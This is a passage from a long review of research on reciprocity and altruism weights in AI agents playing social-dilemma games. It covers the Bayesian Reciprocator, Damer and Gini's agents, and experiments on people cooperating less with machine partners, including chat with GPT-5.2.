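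Other prisoner's dilemmas have two thresholds, because the loss from cooperating depends on what the partner does. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) gives a formula for each. In a common version of the game, a lone defector gets 5 points and a lone cooperator gets 0, and each player gets 3 if both cooperate or 1 if both defect. The formulas imply that a player in this game needs a weight above two thirds to cooperate with a cooperator, but only above one quarter to cooperate with a defector.

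An agent with a fixed weight does not reciprocate. With a weight of 0.5, for example, it gives in every round of the donation game, regardless of what its partner does. To reciprocate, the agent has to become more altruistic when its partner seems altruistic and less so when its partner seems selfish.

### How a small margin decides the outcome

Suppose two players can see each other's weights, which both start at 0.5. After every round, each player sets their own weight to the other's previous weight plus a fixed margin, without going below 0 or above 1.

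| Margin | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | Stop |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Continue |
| +0.1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Continue |

With a margin of −0.05, each player aims to be slightly less generous than the other. Each responds to the other's reduction by reducing its own generosity, and after four rounds neither cares enough to give. With a margin of +0.1, both weights climb to 1. Two players with this margin can start completely selfish and still come to give, because their weights pass one third after four rounds.

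A margin of zero preserves the existing level of generosity and any difference between the players. If one starts at 0.5 and the other at 0.2, they swap weights after every round and take turns giving, so they average 1 point a round instead of 2.

When the two players' margins differ, their weights rise if the margins add up to more than zero and fall if they add up to less. If one player's margin is +0.1 and the partner's is −0.05, both weights rise by 0.05 every two rounds. If the partner's margin is −0.15 instead, the weights fall until the partner's is 0 and the more generous player's is 0.1, and neither gives.

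Real players cannot see each other's weights, and moves in the donation game reveal only whether a weight is above one third. Suppose an agent initially considers all weights from 0 to 1 equally likely and judges its partner by the last move alone. Its estimate is then 0.67 after a favour, the midpoint between one third and 1, and 0.17 after a refusal. With a margin of 0.1, the agent gives after a favour and withholds after a refusal, which is tit-for-tat. Two such agents that start out selfish can no longer become generous step by step, because neither can see the other's small increases in weight. Damer and Gini (2008), in *A Minimally Constrained Environment for the Study of Cooperation*, point out the same problem in the common prisoner's dilemma described above, where an observer cannot tell a hostile player from one with a weight of 0.5.

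### What feigned generosity earns

If the agent believed whatever weight a person reported, the person could claim a weight of 1, collect 3 points a round and give nothing. Damer and Gini simulated such claims in randomly generated games and found that a selfish player gains by claiming to be altruistic and that a partner who believes the claim loses.

An agent that judges people only by their moves makes the pretence harder, since a person has to give favours to seem generous. What the person gains by then stopping depends on how quickly the agent lowers its estimate. Suppose the agent estimates the person's weight at 1, its margin is 0.1 and the continuation probability is 0.8. If each refusal lowers the estimate by 0.1, the agent keeps giving for eight rounds after the person stops. The person can expect about 12.5 points from this, compared with 10 from continuing to cooperate. If each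 refusal lowers the estimate by 0.2, the agent gives for four rounds, and the person can expect 8.9 points.

Damer's *Cooperation in Games* (2019) describes two other ways to exploit an agent that tries to be slightly nicer than its partner. A selfish partner can ignore the agent's kindness and still gain a little from the agent being nicer. In the donation game this gain is zero, because a weight of 0.1 is too low for the agent to give anything. The partner can also look for moves that seem generous but require no sacrifice. The donation game has no such moves, but more complicated games often do.

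### Tracking a partner through changing games

Damer and Gini designed their agent for a long series of different games. In each, both players choose among 16 actions, and each of the 256 combinations gives each player a random payoff between 0 and 1. No action has a label such as "cooperate", and tit-for-tat is impossible because the same choice never comes up twice. But with so many actions, a single choice can reveal much more about the weight a player puts on the other's payoff than granting or refusing a favour does.

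The agent replaces both players' payoffs with their utilities, using its own weight and an estimate of the partner's, and plays its part of a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game. Damer reports that average payoffs rise from 0.80 to 0.90 when both players adopt a weight of 1, and to 0.87 with weights of only 0.2. A player facing an altruistic partner earns slightly more with a weight of 0.1 than with 0. The partner can then aim for an outcome that is good for both, without the risk that the player will take a tiny gain that hurts the partner.

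The agent estimates the partner's weight with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses and favours those that predict well. In *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents*, Damer and Gini used 400 guesses. Each specifies the partner's weight, what the partner believes about the agent's weight, and how the partner chooses when a game has several equilibria. After every move, the agent multiplies the importance of each guess by the probability that the guess assigned to that move. When a few guesses dominate, the agent draws a new set near them.

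The agent sets its own weight 0.1 above its estimate of the partner's. It never sets the weight below 0, because taking revenge would lower its own score, or above 1, because two players who each care more about the other than about themselves hinder each other. Damer and Gini paired agents of this type with each other and tried margins from −0.5 to 0.5. Only margins of zero or more led to cooperation and higher payoffs.

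They also tested the agent on partners that changed. Some partners' weights and beliefs drifted by a random amount after each game. The agent's payoffs stayed high even when the typical change was 0.5, half the distance between complete selfishness and equal concern. Other partners switched to entirely new values at random. The agent could not learn anything useful when the chance of a switch was above 5% per game. At 25%, it had only about four games to learn about each new version of its partner. When drift and occasional switches occurred together, it still earned more than an agent that did not learn.

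These partners changed at random, so the tests measure how well the agent keeps up with changes but not how it handles someone who changes in order to exploit it. The agent also keeps trying to be a little nicer to a hostile partner, however much evidence it has that the partner will not change.

Damer later studied how far an agent should compromise, using a simpler game in which players take turns choosing from a fixed list of outcomes. Against a partner that learned, the agent did best by insisting on an exchange that favoured itself and punishing anything else, much like an extortioner. When it didn't know whether the partner could learn, it did best by starting with greedy terms and softening them later. It softened them sooner when it expected partners to learn slowly.

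### The Bayesian Reciprocator

A more recent agent asks what kind of player its partner is. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. It maximises

own points + Σ (partner's points × probability that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator),

where the sum covers all the other players. The altruism weight is therefore a probability. The agent cares about others only as far as it believes that they care about others in the same way.

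In the basic version, the agent considers three types of partner: reciprocators like itself, altruists with a fixed weight of 1, and selfish players. It starts by assigning a probability of 50% to its own type and 25% to each of the others. Since 50% is more than one third, it opens the donation game with a favour.

After each move, the agent uses Bayes' rule to multiply the probability of each type by how likely that type was to make the move. Suppose players take turns and make the wrong move 5% of the time. The table shows what the agent concludes from a partner's first move.

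| Partner's first move | Reciprocator | Altruist | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives | 65.5% | 32.8% | 1.7% |
| Withholds | 9.1% | 4.5% | 86.4% |
| Withholds after the agent withheld | 65.5% | 1.7% | 32.8% |
| Gives after the agent withheld | 9.1% | 86.4% | 4.5% |

The last two rows require the agent to consider what the partner thinks of it. If the agent has just withheld a favour, a partner who reciprocates should think badly of it and withhold too, so the agent does not take the partner's refusal as a sign of selfishness. This could lead to endless reasoning about what each player believes the other believes. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid that by assuming that players who have seen the same moves know that they have all seen them, so one shared set of beliefs is enough.

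The agent can therefore repair a mistake, which a pair of tit-for-tat players cannot do. If it withholds its first favour by accident and the partner retaliates, the agent still thinks the partner is probably a reciprocator, so it gives on its next turn. This brings the partner's belief in the agent back to 50%, and the partner gives too. The Bayesian Reciprocator also forgives more easily later in a relationship, since one refusal counts for little after many favours.

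The last row shows a drawback in how the agent treats a partner who answers a refusal with a favour. Such a partner is probably an altruist, and the agent does not count altruists as its own kind. The agent's weight falls to 9% and it gives nothing more, although it still accepts favours. It would treat an unconditionally generous person much as the 2004 negotiating agent did. This also protects the agent from the refitting agent's slide into permanent defection, because its help goes to partners who would stop helping a selfish player.

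### Evolutionary success and a person who isn't on the list

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in simulated evolution, where players tend to copy the types that earn the most and occasionally switch type at random. In one set of simulations, the three types faced a new decision every time, with different amounts to give and sometimes a choice of whom to help. Selfish players were the most common type when each pair met only once or twice in private, but Bayesian Reciprocators were the most common when pairs met three or more times. In games of nine rounds, Bayesian Reciprocators remained the most common as long as players made less than about 30% of their moves by mistake.

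Reciprocators could also succeed when no pair met twice, provided enough players saw other people's encounters. They could then help those who had treated others well. This was more fragile, because selfish players took over once observers misperceived 7.5% or more of the moves. Unlike a mistaken move, which everyone sees the same way, a misperceived move leaves players with conflicting beliefs that they wrongly think they share.

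The researchers then added the Bayesian Reciprocator to the repeated prisoner's dilemma alongside tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, extortion and other established strategies. Without it, cooperative strategies broke down when players made more than about 10% of their moves by mistake. It still beat the other strategies when mistakes were two to three times as frequent, and it was the most common type in nearly every condition.

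Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake the agent's signal, because the only way to look like a reciprocator is to behave like one. This argument holds less well against a strategic person. With the three types and the 5% error rate above, a favour and a refusal are equally strong evidence in opposite directions. A person who alternates between giving and refusing, starting with a favour, keeps the agent's weight moving between 65.5% and 50%, so the agent gives every time. The person averages 2.5 points a round and the agent 0.5, whereas full cooperation would earn each of them 2.

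An agent would soon recognise a partner who gives every other time if its list of possible types included such partners. In the simulations, the agent's initial list included every type in the tournament. But a designer cannot list every strategy a person might invent, and an agent with an incomplete list will settle on whichever listed type fits best, like the learners that Esponda and Pouzo analysed.

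No people played against the agent, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did not compare its choices with human ones. They cite earlier models of the same family that matched people's judgements, for instance about whether one individual was helping or hindering another, but matching people's judgements of kindness is only part of reciprocating as people do.

### Learning what counts as kind

So far, the agent has known the payoffs and only had to estimate how much its partner cared about them. In a video game, it may first have to learn which actions help others. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained agents to do this while they played. A selfish learner, the "innovator", played with one or more "imitators". Each imitator had a network that estimated how much an action raised or lowered its own future reward, and it used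 this as a measure of niceness. On top of its ordinary reward, it received a penalty equal to

(own niceness − innovator's niceness)².

The penalty is smallest when the two are equally nice, so imitators aimed for a margin of zero. They adjusted within a single game, which let the selfish innovator learn that harming others soon led them to harm it. Imitators that copied only the innovator's general way of playing, without matching its niceness, did no better than selfish agents.

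Eccles and colleagues first used Coins, a game in which two players of different colours collect coins in a small room. Any coin is worth 1 point to the player who takes it, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2. Leaving such a coin means giving up 1 point, and if the other player then collects it, they are 3 points better off, the same amounts as in the donation game. The network learned to rate taking the other player's coins as harmful and taking one's own as neutral, and total payoffs were higher than between two selfish learners.

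An older method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, did better still, achieving almost perfect cooperation in Coins. It learns one cooperative and one selfish way of playing in advance and switches between them. Eccles and colleagues think that its clear-cut responses are easier for a partner to learn from than gradual ones. Their own method was easier to use in larger games, such as one where five players had to clean a river before apples would grow. In that game, four imitators induced the innovator to help with the cleaning. But the innovator had learned to cooperate only with partners who responded to what it did, so when the researchers replaced the imitators with copies of the innovator and continued training, the agents soon cleaned less and rewards fell.

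### Altruism or a taste for the task

People's preferences may also be unknown. A cook who passes ingredients to a colleague may care about the colleague or may just enjoy passing ingredients. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that an observer can distinguish the two motives if each individual appears in at least two groups whose behaviour differs enough. A cook who helps only because of what the colleague wants will act differently with a colleague who wants something else.

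In simulated three-player games, the researchers' best method estimated altruism weights with an error of 0.024 when it had data from several groups, and 0.352 when it had the same amount of data from one group. Random guessing would give an error of 1. The researchers also simulated a kitchen where three slightly spiteful cooks worked in pairs. Their program learned each cook's goals from this behaviour, which let them build an assistant with any altruism weight they chose. When they raised the weight of an assistant built with an existing method, it did not help its partner more, and sometimes it did more harm.

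The method assumes that each individual gives everybody the same fixed weight, so it doesn't cover the agents in this section, whose generosity depends on the partner. It could also misclassify self-interest as altruism, because a selfish person who expects favours back can make the same moves as someone with a weight above one third. An agent should therefore use its estimate to predict what the partner will do while more rounds are expected, not to judge how altruistic the partner is.

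### People playing Coins with kind and selfish agents

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, had 501 people play Coins with agents trained to have different levels of concern for others. Selfish agents tried to maximise their own reward, and prosocial ones tried to balance their reward with their partner's. In training, selfish agents took coins of both colours and earned about zero in total, while prosocial agents learned not to take each other's coins. The researchers also made a clumsy version of each type by replacing half its moves with random ones. Each agent's level of concern was fixed, so the agents did not set their generosity by an estimate of the person's.

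In the first study, 101 people played twelve one-minute rounds with the four agents for 10 cents a point. After each round they rated the agent's warmth and competence, and after every second round they compared the last two agents. The 99 people in the second study did the same with 2 points added to every payoff, so that nobody could lose points. In the third study, 301 people each played one round with one agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone.

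People rated the prosocial agents as much warmer than the selfish ones, and in the first two studies they preferred both prosocial agents to either selfish agent. They also preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the skilful one, perhaps because it was worse at taking their coins. Ratings of warmth and competence predicted preferences better than people's own scores did.

| Study | Variation explained by people's scores | Variation explained by their ratings |
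|---|---|---|
| First | 36% | 44% |
| Second | 21% | 50% |
| Third | 10% | 24% |

Warmth accounted for most of this. In the third study, each additional point of rated warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person would play with the agent again, while competence made no significant difference. In the first two studies, people tended to prefer agents that seemed less competent.

McKee and colleagues measured which agents people liked, which does not show whether people returned the agents' restraint. Some comments suggest that a few did. One participant felt bad because an agent had been "too nice" and tried not to take many points from it. Others, though, had exploited a prosocial agent and said they felt guilty about it. The selfish agents made people angry, and one participant wanted to download the program's code and erase the agent from the game.

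## People playing a partner they know is a machine

Some of McKee and colleagues' participants felt guilty about exploiting a kind agent, but most research finds that people treat machines less considerately than they treat each other. People usually cooperate less with a machine than with another person in the same game, a difference that researchers call the machine penalty. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that drivers also refuse to give way to self-driving cars more often than to cars driven by people.

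People might cooperate less because they expect machines to be selfish. Or they might expect machines to cooperate and take advantage of it.

### Favours that people expect but do not repay

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these explanations in *Algorithm exploitation*. They recruited people online to play a game once, either with an anonymous person or with an AI that copied how people had played the same game. Participants knew which kind of partner they had, and most also predicted what their partner would do.

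The clearest test of returning a favour was a trust game with 403 participants. One player, the truster, could end the game at once, giving both players 30 points, or let the other player, the trustee, decide. The trustee then chose either 70 points for each player or 100 for themselves and none for the truster. Each point was worth two cents. In the other games in the table, players moved simultaneously.

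| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, as truster | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust game, as trustee | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person in every game. But they cooperated significantly less with the AI in the prisoner's dilemma, in Chicken and when acting as trustees. In all three cases, they could earn more by defecting against a cooperative partner. Trusters could not, and they trusted the AI as often as they trusted people.

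In the stag hunt, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 50 points instead of 100, but the cooperator gets nothing. Someone who mainly wanted to beat the machine would defect here too. People defected against the machine only slightly more often than against a human partner, and the difference was not significant. Karpus and colleagues conclude that people were motivated by the extra points rather than by a wish to beat the machine.

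Trusting someone can be self-interested, because the truster hopes to end up with 70 points instead of 30. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed another game in which the partner could do the participant a favour with no prospect of gain. The participant then chose between $1 for each player and $2 for themselves and nothing for the partner. Among participants who had received the favour from a person, 43% chose to share, compared with 22% of those who had received it from an AI. Participants who kept all the money felt significantly less guilty when their partner was an AI than when it was a person.

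An agent that learned from this treatment would stop being generous. Trusting earns more than the safe 30 points only if trustees share more than about 43% of the time. People shared with each other often enough to make trust worthwhile, and the AI copied their behaviour. But only 34% of people who knew they were playing an AI shared, so trusting them would earn about 24 points on average. If the AI's model were refitted to these people, its best response would be to end the game at once. Karpus and colleagues warn that machines may become less cooperative in this way if they learn from their own dealings with people.

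In later versions of the trust game, half the participants learned that the AI earned money for an institution. They were still keen to exploit it. But all of these games ended after one encounter, so they measure whether people repay a favour when doing so can't affect a later encounter. Reuben and Suetens found that most players do not cooperate in a round they know is the last, even with another person. A repeated game could produce a different result.

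### The same games in Japan

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. They used translated instructions and similar payments, and compared the results with those of the 604 American participants in the earlier study.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that Japanese participants would exploit the AI too, though possibly less. Instead, people in Japan cooperated as much with the AI as with each other. They also felt the same about exploiting a cooperative partner whether it was a person or a machine, whereas Americans felt bad only about exploiting people.

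This pattern fits the idea that guilt makes people return favours, but it cannot prove it, because people in the two countries may differ in many other ways. For example, the researchers cite work in which more Japanese than Americans believed that robots can have emotions. Still, the result shows that the machine penalty is not a fixed human response.

### When people know and the game continues

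S# got people to cooperate in repeated games, but the interface hid which players were programs. In a 2019 experiment, researchers told participants, truthfully or falsely, that their partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma was a human or a bot. This let the researchers separate the effect of the label from the effect of the partner's play. Karpus and colleagues summarise the result by saying that cooperation collapses once people know they are dealing with a machine.

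In *The “Human Factor” in Prisoner’s Dilemma Cooperation* (2021), Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues trained an AI to imitate the people in their earlier sessions. In prisoner's dilemmas with a fixed number of rounds, people cooperated 60% to 80% of the time with each other and only 20% to 40% of the time with the AI, although they had at first expected the same level of cooperation from both. They also gave emotional reasons for their decisions less often when playing the AI. The researchers attribute the gap in cooperation to a lack of empathy with the machine rather than fear of it.

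*Exploiting the machine* (2025), a later paper by the same team, reports more mixed results from games in which the artificial agent played on behalf of a human. People were as likely to cooperate with it as with a person in one-shot games but less likely to do so in repeated ones. It was also more common for players to expect cooperation and defect anyway when their partner was the artificial agent.

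Guilt doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because it should also have produced a gap in the one-shot games, and none appeared there. In a repeated game, people also have to consider how their partner will react to a defection, and they may expect a machine to react differently from a person.

### One conversation with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had students at two British universities play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model that, unlike the agents above, could hold a conversation. Each round had a 0.8 probability of being followed by another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator nothing. A player who cooperated therefore gave up 7 points to give a cooperating partner 30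 more, or 17 points to give a defecting partner 20 more.

The 234 participants each played seven games and knew whether their partner was an AI or a person. Three groups played with an AI. One could not chat with it, one chatted with it for up to three minutes before each game, and one chatted with it before every round. The fourth group played with another person and chatted before every round. The table lists how often the participants themselves cooperated.

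| Partner and chat | All rounds | First rounds | Last three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | 58% | 55% |
| AI, one chat before play | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| AI, chat every round | 85% | 89% | 83% |
| Person, chat every round | 76% | 83% | 80% |

A single conversation was enough to produce the increase. In an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, chatting before every round raised cooperation between people by a further 11 percentage points. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use the extra conversations to repair cooperation after a defection, and that there was little to repair with an AI that began almost every game by cooperating.

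When people could chat before every round, they cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with another person. The difference was just short of significant at the usual 5% level, and it shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The experiment therefore found no machine penalty when people could talk.

Anwar and Georgalos had no group in which two people played without chat, so they could not measure the penalty against machine partners in silent games. Their results therefore cannot show that talking removed it. Dvorak and Fehrler's participants cooperated only 26% of the time without chat, but their game randomly changed each player's move 10% of the time, which made cooperation riskier.

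Location is another weakness. Both groups that chatted with the AI were at Lancaster, while the silent group and the human pairs were at Birmingham, so comparing chat with silence, or the AI with a person, also means comparing students at different universities. The researchers do not expect this to matter because the universities recruited similar students in the same way. The 35-point increase is too large to attribute to location with any confidence, but the 8-point difference between partners is easier to doubt.

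### Defection that did not pay

The low cooperation in the silent group looks like people exploiting a cooperative machine. The AI cooperated in the first round of at least 98% of games, while people defected in the first round of about 40%. Cooperation broke down in 64% of the games, and the person defected first in nearly all of these.

But people did not gain by it. Without chat, the AI mostly played tit-for-tat. A person who cooperates throughout with a tit-for-tat partner can expect 150 points from a game, while one who always defects can expect

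37 + 4 × 17 = 105 points,

since four more rounds follow the opening one on average. At eight pence a point, always defecting lost a person an expected £3.60 if the experimenters picked that game for payment. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of the silent group followed this strategy.

This differs from the trust game, where taking advantage of the AI earned 30 extra points for certain. Some students may have expected to defect without the AI defecting in return. If the AI cooperated after a share q of defections, always defecting would earn 105 + 80q points, which exceeds 150 when q is above 56%. Others may have doubted that the AI would keep cooperating. The share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three, so some people seem to have learned that cooperating earned more points.

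A person who always defects sees the AI start by cooperating and then stop, so they learn that the AI punishes defection. They never find out what would have happened if they had cooperated. This is the problem of the self-confirming equilibrium, except that here the person rather than the agent holds the untested belief.

### Why high cooperation says little about reciprocity

Anwar and Georgalos estimated what share of people used each of six strategies. The two-round punisher in the table defects for two rounds after a defection and then cooperates again.

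| Strategy | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Two-round punisher | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |

The researchers conclude from the last two columns that people who can talk every round reciprocate when their partner is a person but cooperate unconditionally when it is the AI. The difference in tit-for-tat is statistically clear. The difference in unconditional cooperation is not quite significant at the 5% level, and an estimated 54% of the people chatting with the AI still used strategies that respond to defection.

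The cooperative strategies are barely distinguishable in these data, because only rounds after a defection help tell them apart. Those rounds made up 47% of the total in the silent group and 28% in the human pairs, but only 16% in each of the two groups that chatted with the AI.

When cooperation broke down in games with chat, the AI defected first in only 3% to 13% of cases. Many of the informative rounds therefore show how people behaved after their own defection, not how they responded to an unprovoked defection by the AI. An experimenter could learn much more by making the AI occasionally defect at random.

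Conclusions about strategy also changed between versions of the paper. In March 2026, Anwar and Georgalos wrote that conditional rules sustained cooperation with the AI and that people did not come to trust it as they trust each other. The October version, which had its own group of human pairs, describes play with the AI as mostly unconditional. The finding that people cooperate at a high rate after chat is much more secure than any account of the strategies behind it.

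The AI's play counts as reciprocal altruism, at least without chat, since it almost always punished defection. The experiment shows that people helped a partner that helped them, but gives little evidence about whether they would have stopped if it had stopped helping them.

The experiment also let only the students learn how their partner behaves from one game to the next. The AI's weights, the numbers set when a language model is trained, stayed fixed, and each game began with a fresh copy that had no memory of earlier games. Like the agents that Weis and colleagues trained, it could adjust to its partner within a game using the history of play and, where there was chat, the conversation. But it could not learn over seven games that students often defect against a silent AI. The result therefore does not show whether cooperation would survive if a company retrained the model on such games.

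### Whose threats were empty?

Anwar and Georgalos also compared what players wrote with what they did. In the group that chatted with the AI before every round, players kept 98% of their promises to cooperate if the partner did. But when players threatened to punish defection just after the partner had defected, which happened 108 times, they then defected only half the time.

However, the figures combine both sides' messages, so they mainly reflect the AI's. About 64% of the AI's contributions in this group contained a threat, compared with 1.6% of people's. That is roughly 544 threats from the AI and 14 from people, so at least 94 of the 108 cases must have involved a threat by the AI. The figures for promises also mainly reflect the AI, since people rarely made conditional promises to cooperate.

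The AI may have left half of its threats unfulfilled because a conversation came before every round, so a person who had defected could apologise or promise to return to cooperation before the AI made its next move. Letting the threat lapse would then restore cooperation sooner. It would also let a strategic person easily escape punishment, and the experiment was not designed to measure how many people did this.

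Without chat, the AI punished for 2.4 rounds on average, and about six in ten punishments lasted until the end of the game. People punished less often and more briefly. Anwar and Georgalos connect the AI's behavior with a finding in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) that the older model GPT-4 tends not to forgive even a single defection.

A single defection loses more points against an unforgiving partner. In the game with GPT-5.2, someone who defects once against a tit-for-tat player and then accepts a round of punishment can expect 133 points, 17 fewer than for steady cooperation. If the partner never forgives, the same defection leaves at most 105 points. But a long punishment does not prove that GPT-5.2 was unforgiving, because a tit-for-tat player also keeps defecting against someone who never returns to cooperation. The strategy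 estimates for the silent games were 90% for tit-for-tat and only 8% for grim trigger, the strategy that never forgives.

Akata and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did not respond to changes in the continuation probability. According to Anwar and Georgalos, an earlier version of Kasberger and colleagues' study reported the same for GPT-3.5. Dal Bó and Fréchette showed that experienced people respond strongly to this probability. A model that does not respond to it may keep offering favours when the relationship is about to end and its partner has little reason to return them. Anwar and Georgalos used a single continuation probability, so they could not test whether GPT-5.2 has the same weakness.

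### Fair agents and agents that always cooperate

Wang, Song and colleagues varied the machine's character in an experiment with 1,152 students in three Chinese cities. The students played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner in every round. Each player sent two messages before choosing. Partners were either other students or agents based on GPT-4, and the researchers ran every condition both with and without telling participants which kind of partner they had.

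The agents differed only in the instructions describing their character. Cooperative agents aimed to help their partner, selfish agents aimed to maximise their own score, and fair agents balanced their own interest with the common interest, leaning slightly towards their own. The researchers did not instruct any of them to cooperate, defect or keep agreements.

| Agent | How it played | Human cooperation, compared with human pairs |
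|---|---|---|
| Fair | Mostly cooperated, sometimes broke agreements | No significant difference |
| Cooperative | Almost always cooperated and kept agreements | Significantly lower |
| Selfish | Mostly defected, often broke agreements | Much lower |

These results come from the groups that knew their partner was a machine. The main findings were the same when the researchers didn't say whether the partner was a machine.

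The cooperative agents failed even though participants considered them more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners. When asked how often others in the same situation would cooperate, some people paired with cooperative agents expected others to exploit the agents, while some expected others to cooperate in return. People paired with fair agents expected more cooperation than any other group, including people in human pairs.

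Wang, Song and colleagues explain the fair agents' success by strong reciprocity, which means being willing to cooperate but ready to stop when others do not. The fair agents usually broke agreements to avoid risk or an unequal result. Across all the agents, people cooperated most with those that broke a few promises and least with those that broke many. The agents also differed in other ways, including how they wrote, so this correlation does not show that breaking a promise makes people more cooperative.

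The design also limits what the result shows about returning favours. People had a new partner each round, so they could not reward or punish a particular agent later, and defecting always earned them more in that round. They could only guess from the messages whether an agent would tolerate being exploited. The fair agents may have won the students' cooperation because they seemed to expect something in return, even though they could not retaliate in a later round.

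Always cooperating would be an even worse policy for an agent in a repeated game, where a person can confirm that defecting has no consequences and keep doing it. Anwar and Georgalos describe a design in which GPT-5.2 had no instruction to be fair, yet it mostly behaved as a reciprocator. It could therefore both earn people's cooperation and defend itself against those who withheld it.

### Guilt, retaliation and conversation

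Reduced guilt is the best explanation for the gap in one-off games. People expected the machine to cooperate, faced no penalty for exploiting it and felt less guilty afterwards. The Japanese results fit this explanation, because people who felt the same about human and machine partners also treated them alike. The main evidence against it is the later Spanish study, which found no gap in one-shot games. Reduced guilt also cannot explain why students defected against GPT-5.2 even though doing so lost them money.

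Although people don't feel guilty toward machines, they still get angry at them. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) reports on experiments with more than 6,000 participants, who sacrificed money to punish unfair algorithms as often as unfair people and got about as angry. People are therefore likely to retaliate against a machine that treats them badly, but may not feel they owe a favour to one that treats them well, which is bad for both sides in a long relationship.

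Beliefs about retaliation may matter more once a game repeats, but researchers have hardly measured them. Karpus and colleagues and the Spanish team asked whether people expected their partner to cooperate. Someone can give the same answer about a person and a machine but expect them to react very differently to a defection. People who think a machine will cooperate whatever they do have no selfish reason to cooperate in return.

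Some indirect evidence suggests that people consider how a machine works. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma against learning algorithms. The theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's choices better when the algorithm maximised its profit than when it imitated humans. A partner that obviously maximises its own profit may make people think harder about incentives.

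Expectations can also reduce cooperation even when no machine takes part directly. In Kube's *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI* (2026), people contributed less to a common fund when other group members were allowed to consult an AI. They also expected others to contribute less, but about the same share of people were willing to match what others gave.

Conversation has the largest measured effect, but it is not enough by itself. People reached agreements with Wang, Song and colleagues' selfish and cooperative agents about as often as with each other, but then broke many of their agreements with the agents. Keeping agreements seems to help when people play with the same partner repeatedly. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60% to 80% of people proposed, promised and chose cooperation when their partner, human or AI, repeatedly kept its commitment.

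In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, people also learned about retaliation from the conversation. Before play, 98% of the AI's contributions stated a rule for the game and 96% contained a threat to punish defection. From these messages, students could learn whether the AI would tolerate defection and whether it would keep cooperating. Chat may therefore have worked largely by changing their beliefs about the AI.

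Pairs of people cooperated 76% of the time without this information, even though their messages had a median length of two words and never contained a threat. A short proposal may be enough between people because they already have a good idea of how the other person will react to a broken promise.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by varying what the AI says while keeping its play the same. One version would propose cooperation without mentioning punishment, and another would state its rule without friendly conversation. Before the first round, people would predict how the AI would react to a defection. If the bare rule worked as well as a full conversation, beliefs about retaliation would account for most of the gain. Occasional unprovoked defections by the AI would show whether the people who cooperated were reciprocating or simply being generous.
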